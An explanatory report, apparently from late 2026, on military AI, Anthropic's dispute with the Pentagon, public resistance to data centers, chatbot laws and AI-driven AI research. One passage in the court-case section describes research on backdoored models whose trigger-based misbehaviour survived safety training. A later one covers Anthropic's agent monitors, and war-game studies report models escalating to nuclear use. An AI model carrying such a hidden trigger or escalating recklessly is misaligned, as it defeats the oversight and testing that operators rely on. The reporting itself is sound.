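*Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025) describes an early trial in 2024, when about 2,500 US Marines spent much of the year on exercises around the Pacific. Their intelligence officers used a chatbot from the startup Vannevar Labs to translate and summarize foreign news and to help write reports. The officers said it saved time, but they still had to check its sources.

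GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, brought chatbots to the rest of the department. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million users within six months, about half of the roughly three million people it was meant for. But this is weak evidence of use in command decisions, because a clerk who drafts one memo counts as a user.

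More direct evidence comes from planning tests. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system had to build "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. In one Air Force experiment there that year, AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A general involved said that not all of the AI's plans were workable. In a later round, the Air Force rated 97% of the best system's plans as workable, compared with 48% of the human ones. However, the Air Force set and scored the test itself, and a real enemy would try to make the plans fail.

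COA-GPT, an experimental US Army planner built on an LLM, has undergone a tougher test, in which its plans were played out in a modified video game. It beat other AI systems but lost more of its own troops. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, credits COA-GPT with speeding up planning and reducing staff workload, but warns against forgetting older lessons about the nature of war.

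MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon also wants AI companies to train models on classified data. Models already answer questions about classified documents, but this doesn't change their parameters. Training would store some of the classified information in the parameters. A model might then give better answers about, say, an enemy's radar, but it might also reveal secrets to users without the right clearance.

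### How good is the advice?

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a March 2025 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists three things for commanders to consider before they rely on such a system: whether they understand its purpose, whether conditions differ from those in its training data, and how far it can predict the future. For example, software can estimate when a convoy will run out of fuel, but much less information is available for predicting whether the enemy will surrender.

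Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so the software has probably improved, and they don't measure the performance of LLMs.

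Researchers have tested LLMs in war games, with worrying results. In a January 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run a simulated world of eight countries for 14 turns. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

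War games don't reliably show how often an LLM would recommend such a step to a real commander, because the models were playing national leaders rather than advising them and may have treated the crises as fiction. The studies are more useful as a warning that a model's advice can depend on the wording of a request and fail to reflect details that should change it.

### Do people check it?

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for it in 2024 with 558 people, who saw brief images of simulated drone targets and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then gave them advice that was actually random. When the advice contradicted their choice, people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had been told to imagine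 that a mistake would kill civilians. But they were students and members of the public, and trained officers may do better.

Experience with AI may increase the bias before reducing it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better balanced. A short training course could therefore make overreliance worse. CSET recommends putting an officer in each unit in charge of AI training and of recording mistakes, which would at least show commanders how often the advice is wrong.

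### Is a human in the loop enough?

Armed forces usually answer concerns about AI by pointing to the **human in the loop**, a person who must approve an attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote him and give an example of the savings. In an Army demonstration, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Suppose each team had to handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and everyone worked the whole time:

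- 2,000 people would have 48,000 working hours, or 48 hours per target.
- 20 people would have 480 working hours, or 29 minutes per target.

Software can do targeting work such as copying coordinates from one program to another, but people may also lose the time they had to doubt and recheck a target. Even if 99% of 1,000 targets were correct, ten would be wrong.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also argues that AI narrows the options before a person sees them, and that people under time pressure can't easily verify its recommendations. A commander shown three plans, for example, may never learn that the AI left out a fourth. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, adds that automation bias is strongest in the fast-moving situations where armed forces most want AI. It calls on Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions.

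The military's reply has some force, because people made terrible targeting mistakes long before LLMs. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials had the wrong location for the intended target and their databases listed the embassy at its old address. Faster staff work with AI can also give commanders more time to think, but only if they don't use that time to attack more targets, and in Iran they attacked a great many.

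### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. One strike that day hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

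There is little dispute that the school was mistaken for part of a neighboring Iranian naval base. It had once belonged to the base, which was a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed there was a school. But reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

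AI's role in the mistake is less clear. Semafor's sources blamed people. In July, three people told CNN that officials had ignored warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed overreliance on AI, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

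These accounts are compatible. If Maven took the site from a database that listed it as military, the software may have worked as designed and still recommended a school. The ignored warnings are the strongest evidence that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard, because people were involved in the decision and had been told to check again. They are also evidence against blaming AI alone, since the software seems to have issued them.

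Nobody has shown that an LLM helped to choose the school as a target. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

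Some targeting experts want more automation in response. Software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review, The Decoder reports. That might well have saved the school, but only if officers had to resolve each warning before going ahead.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The day before the war began, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the reasons for Trump's order. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

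In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous combat and surveillance. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that suppliers should not have a veto over the military.

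Both positions are reasonable up to a point. An elected government, not a company, should decide how to fight a war. But a model may be unable to do a lawful task safely, and its manufacturer may know more about that than the customer. US law also permits a lot, since no statute bans autonomous weapons outright.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

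Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump issued his order, which gave the Pentagon six months to transition, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that US forces used AI in the opening strikes on Iran despite the order. The formal label followed on 3 March. The next day, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

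### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Declined to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

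In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, the government's lawyers argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

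The appeals court gave more weight to the military's judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The majority opinion found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

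The concern about hidden sabotage is technically sound. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The military tests each new version of Claude before using it, but tests can miss a trigger that nobody knows to look for. That risk applies to every supplier's models, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust the company.

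On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the request was still pending in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but under the California ruling it can't stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

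## Who is resisting AI, and what have they achieved?

The protest movement Michelle Kim describes in the resistance entry has had its clearest successes against data centers. In November 2026, US voters opposed data centers in almost every local ballot measure about them. Campaigners have also won rules for companion chatbots, and authors have won a large settlement, but nobody has persuaded the leading companies to stop building more powerful models.

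### Who objects to what

People who object to AI often have little else in common.

| Grievance | Who is most active | What they usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills, water use and noise from data centers | Residents, environmental groups, politicians of both parties | Bans, pauses or stricter terms for new sites |
| Jobs | Unions, writers, actors | A say in how employers use AI |
| Harm to teenagers | Parents, child-safety groups | Safety rules for chatbots, and companies that pay for harm |
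| Military use and surveillance | Some technology workers, civil liberties groups | Limits on what companies let armed forces do |
| Copyright | Authors, artists, musicians, publishers | Payment, and the right to refuse |
| Loss of control over AI | Some AI researchers, groups such as PauseAI | A pause in building the most powerful systems |

A victory on one of these issues may do nothing for the others. If a company moves a data center to the next county, the first county's residents get what they wanted, but someone who fears uncontrollable AI gains nothing.

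### The London march and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, by the organizers' count. They wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a first step toward binding international rules. PauseAI's British branch organized the march with a new group called Pull the Plug and others. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a mixed crowd worried about safety, jobs, democracy and art. After the march, the marchers discussed their fears in small groups.

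A march of three hundred people is small for London. A much broader coalition met in New Orleans in January and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. It has been signed by 313 organizations and 908 individuals, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft.

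The declaration has more than 30 principles. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. They also want an off switch for powerful systems, pre-release tests of whether chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. They oppose legal personhood for AI.

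The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of these principles. It added its own statement calling for collective bargaining and copyright protection, neither of which the declaration mentions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that helped coordinate the declaration, also polled 1,004 likely voters. Eighty percent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) had respondents choose between pairs of opposing statements. That format leaves out middle positions, and the institute campaigns for one of the answers, so independent polls are better evidence.

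### Why data centers attract so much opposition

Most people have no direct access to AI executives, but they can oppose a data center at a zoning meeting. Opponents usually cite higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and lost green space. Republican officials more often object to tax breaks and strain on the power grid, and Democrats to environmental damage. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over these issues for years. In a poll that Waging Nonviolence (2026) cites, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

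The effect on bills depends heavily on who pays for new power lines and plants. Suppose a utility's upgrades for a data center cost $100 million a year, and the data center pays $60 million of that. If a million households share the rest, each pays an extra $40 a year. If the data center pays $120 million instead, the utility could cut each household's bill by $20. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay rates that cover the full cost of its data centers' electricity. This promise is a good answer to complaints about bills if regulators can check it, but it doesn't address noise.

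The industry's other main reply is that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. The tax revenue can be substantial, but the permanent jobs are few relative to the investment. Developers expected a $550 million project in Jay, Maine, to create more than 800 construction jobs but only about 100 permanent ones, or about one for every $5.5 million.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports at least $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects for all of 2025. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

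These totals depend on two definitions, which Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* sets out:

- **Blocked:** the authorities refuse permission, or the developer withdraws the proposal in response to local opposition.
- **Delayed:** the original timetable has slipped, for example because of a lawsuit or a longer review, but the developer is still seeking approval.

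That earlier report covered May 2024 to March 2025 and found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. A single $14 billion proposal near Phoenix, Arizona, accounted for over three quarters of the blocked total. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. The largest delayed project was a $24.7 billion development beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, which QTS, one of its developers, abandoned in July 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). The totals therefore don't show how much development was permanently stopped.

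Data Center Watch also warns against giving opponents all the credit, because power shortages and market changes delay projects too. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, and sells detailed reports, so it benefits from interest in the subject. But people in the industry describe the same trend. Andy Cvengros, who works on data center deals at the real estate company JLL, told Fortune (2026) that opposition was "becoming a huge problem".

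Opposition hasn't yet reduced total data center construction. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, almost 25% more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). But many of those sites got their permits before the opposition grew, so the effect of this year's refusals may not show up until 2027 or later.

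### Statewide pauses in Maine and New York

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, which would have blocked those larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* explains that Mills supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a project in Jay, on the site of a paper mill that had provided about 22% of the town's tax base. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, according to Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. Opponents did get a separate law, signed by Mills, that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

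Maine's attempt had failed, but on 14 July New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause in state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). The order may still matter, because by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to the state's grid (Linklaters, 2026).

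President Trump and technology companies argue that state restrictions reduce employment and help China catch up. A one-year pause in New York is unlikely to determine whether China catches up, but similar pauses in many states could slow American companies considerably.

### The November votes

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on 3 November, and in 40 of them they favored restrictions or rejected data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Urbana banned data centers outright, while Sunbury and Defiance banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450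 million.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community.

A score of 40 to 1 overstates the opposition, because many of these measures came from places where residents had already organized. Some of the measures were only advisory. But the exit poll suggests other communities might have voted similarly.

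The elections for governor could have larger effects. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after campaigning for a moratorium until the state passes new rules on water, electricity and other matters. The Republican governor she defeated, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits in September. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want pauses. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned US capacity.

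AI companies and investors had tried to prevent this. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions of dollars on the elections. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, says the network achieved little with the money. Ruddock also cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that many voters were angry about the cost of living in general.

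*Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* reports two acts of violence by opponents.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Parents have had some success with state laws, and some have sued AI companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

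New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for detecting signs that a user may be suicidal and for directing that person to a crisis service. They must also tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users and adds protections for users the company knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them every three hours to take a break, and the company must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using such chatbots.

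The crisis procedures are probably more useful than the reminders. Character.AI already told users that its characters weren't real when Setzer was using it. Companies have also gone further than these laws require. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while it was facing several lawsuits. (The separate laws on sexual deepfakes are another success for campaigners.)

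### Copyright, jobs and military work

AI companies argue that training on copyrighted work is **fair use**, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. The main rulings of 2025 partly favored each side.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use. |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. |
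| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | An image generator's parameters were not an illegal copy of the training pictures. Getty won a narrow trademark claim. |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | OpenAI infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them. |

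The Anthropic settlement covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each. The sum is large, but it compensates authors for past piracy and doesn't give them a right to refuse training. Under the same judge's reasoning, a company can buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it. The Meta ruling is more hopeful for authors, because the judge thought that other plaintiffs with better evidence of lost sales might often win.

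Hollywood writers won one of the best results on jobs after a 148-day strike in 2023. Their contract stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Few other workers have a union with that much power.

Technology workers' influence over military AI has proved fragile. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Anthropic has kept two of its limits on military use, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

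### Is AI malaise the more common reaction?

Amy Nordrum told TechTarget that only a minority of people take part in resistance. She said AI malaise, the mixed mood described in Mat Honan's essay, is "more the mass feeling" and leads people to disengage instead of protesting. She was thinking partly of employees who had made an honest effort to use AI at work and found that it didn't help. She had also heard that software developers were becoming more willing to talk about their difficulties with AI, though admitting this might once have made them look unskilled.

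Polls show widespread unease about AI in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally.

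None of these questions measures malaise directly, because a worried person may be paying close attention. Pew's 38% who are equally concerned and excited may come closest to the mixed feelings Honan describes, but theirs could also be a considered opinion.

Nordrum's contrast looks too sharp after the November elections. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voting takes much less effort than marching, so people who would never join a protest can still act on their unease. But an exit poll leaves out nonvoters, who may be more likely to have checked out.

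Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous. In many poorer countries, Ipsos' online samples are more urban and educated than the population, which may exaggerate the difference.

### Why do people who dislike AI keep using it?

Use has kept growing despite the unease. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with just over 800 million for ChatGPT alone in October 2025. But many people use AI only lightly. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. This is consistent with malaise, since people can find a tool mildly useful without growing to like it.

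People who like AI, including those in more enthusiastic countries, may account for some of the growth, but they can't account for all of it. In the Pew survey, 73% of Americans were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, and 50% were more concerned than excited, so at least 23% (50 + 73 − 100) were in both groups.

One reason is that quitting alone achieves little. Suppose each person's use of AI gives them $10 of benefit but does $15 of harm, spread evenly over a million people. If all million use it, each gains $10 and loses $15, so everyone is worse off by $5. But a person who quits gives up the whole $10 and spares themselves only $0.000015 of harm. People can therefore sensibly keep using AI while voting for rules that would restrain everyone.

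Others have little choice about using AI. An employer may require it, a student may fear falling behind classmates who use it, and search engines now show AI-written answers to people who didn't ask for them.

Many critics also don't object to the tools themselves. The Pro-Human AI Declaration supports "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can still oppose a nearby data center or a race to build superintelligence. Rising use therefore doesn't show that the public has accepted how companies build AI.

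## What did the list leave out, and how reliable are such lists?

The biggest omission is the use of AI to develop AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The list also has no entries on employment, regulation or the effort to make AI behave as people intend. It is a good guide to what a group of well-informed reporters was watching in April, but it is hard to judge as a prediction because there is no agreed test of what "matters".

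### Missing from one list or from both

Some gaps have a simple explanation, since AI coding, companion chatbots, interpretability and data centers were already on the magazine's January list.

Other subjects without an entry on either list include AI research done by AI, employment, regulation and the enormous sums companies are investing. Some come up in other entries. The entry on resistance, for example, covers anger over jobs, and interpretability is partly a way to check whether a model is doing what its developers intended.

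### AI used to develop AI

This omission was easy to defend in April, since Anthropic didn't publish its 26% figure until September. By October the subject was hard to miss. The investor Nathan Benaich (2026) put "AI is building AI" first in the subtitle of his annual survey, *The State of AI Report 2026*.

The table shows how some of Anthropic's own measures have changed. The first four come from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*.

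| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup Claude achieved on a small AI training program | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
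| Research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic got the 80% figure by counting the lines of code merged into its production software and tracing which ones Claude had written. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. But Anthropic's leaders had already cited 90% for a broader count that included scripts and experiments, so part of the rise since May may come from a change in what was counted.

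Calculating the 26% figure took more steps. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) (roughly "Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D") explains that Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. No work reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

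A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations verify such figures. A cutoff can also make steady progress look sudden. If "leading" a task meant doing 75% of it, an improvement from 70% to 80% on every task would raise the share of tasks led from zero to 100%.

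None of this means that research has sped up by the same amount. The estimates shrink as they get closer to actual research progress:

- **Code:** each engineer contributed over 45 times as much per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the same filing. Anthropic had said that even the earlier figure of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.
- **Output as staff see it:** in March, 130 research employees gave a median estimate of 4 times as much output as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
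- **Research speed:** in August, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

A rule from computing called **Amdahl's law** helps to explain how all of these can be true. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

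1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and becomes 8 times faster. The overall speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5 times. Even if programming took no time, the speedup would be only 1.7 times, because the researcher would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and review code. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

People still have the clearest advantage in deciding what to try. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave Mythos Preview the work up to that point and had it suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, rated that suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That figure overstates the model's ability because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice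 could be improved. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

### Will AI research run away?

Observers disagree about what follows from these figures. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

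The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an **intelligence explosion**, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Whether AI progress becomes explosive depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, unless chips or electricity ran out first. If instead each doubling is harder by just enough to cancel out the AI's extra speed, every doubling takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

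The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months fits Patel's view better, but research is not yet twice as fast, which fits Erdil's. Mathematics is also an imperfect guide, because checking a proof by computer takes few computing resources, while a large AI experiment can occupy scarce chips for weeks. Benaich is enthusiastic about AI doing AI research but accepts that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without people.

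### Alignment and employment

**Alignment** means making AI systems pursue what people intend. It becomes more urgent if AI models build their successors, because rare faults in today's models could then compound, as Anthropic warns.

Automated research might also help with alignment. In April, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

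Oversight of agents already relies heavily on AI. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about 0.002%. Each week, a second system flags about 100,000 conversations after the fact, and people review around 50 of them. These figures can't measure how much bad behavior both systems missed.

The case for an entry on employment is weaker because the evidence conflicts. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the US labor market as a whole. Both findings can be right, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. The evidence was still "contested" in November 2026,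 according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026).

### Two other surveys from 2026

AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is a Stanford-based project in which a panel of experts answers the same questions every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November, almost seven months after the magazine's list. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) gives the report's 12 main conclusions. The table matches nine of them with the closest entries on the magazine's list.

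| AI100's conclusion | Closest entry on the magazine's list |
|---|---|
| Scaling drove progress but is meeting limits in data and computing | LLMs+ |
| AI is transforming science | Artificial scientists |
| Cybersecurity is a major area of risk | Supercharged scams |
| Military AI is transforming active conflicts | The new war room |
| People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are genuine | Weaponized deepfakes |
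| The public has had little say | Resistance |
| A few American and Chinese organizations dominate | China's open source bet, in part |
| Investment is unprecedented and may be a bubble | None |
| Governance is fragmented | None |

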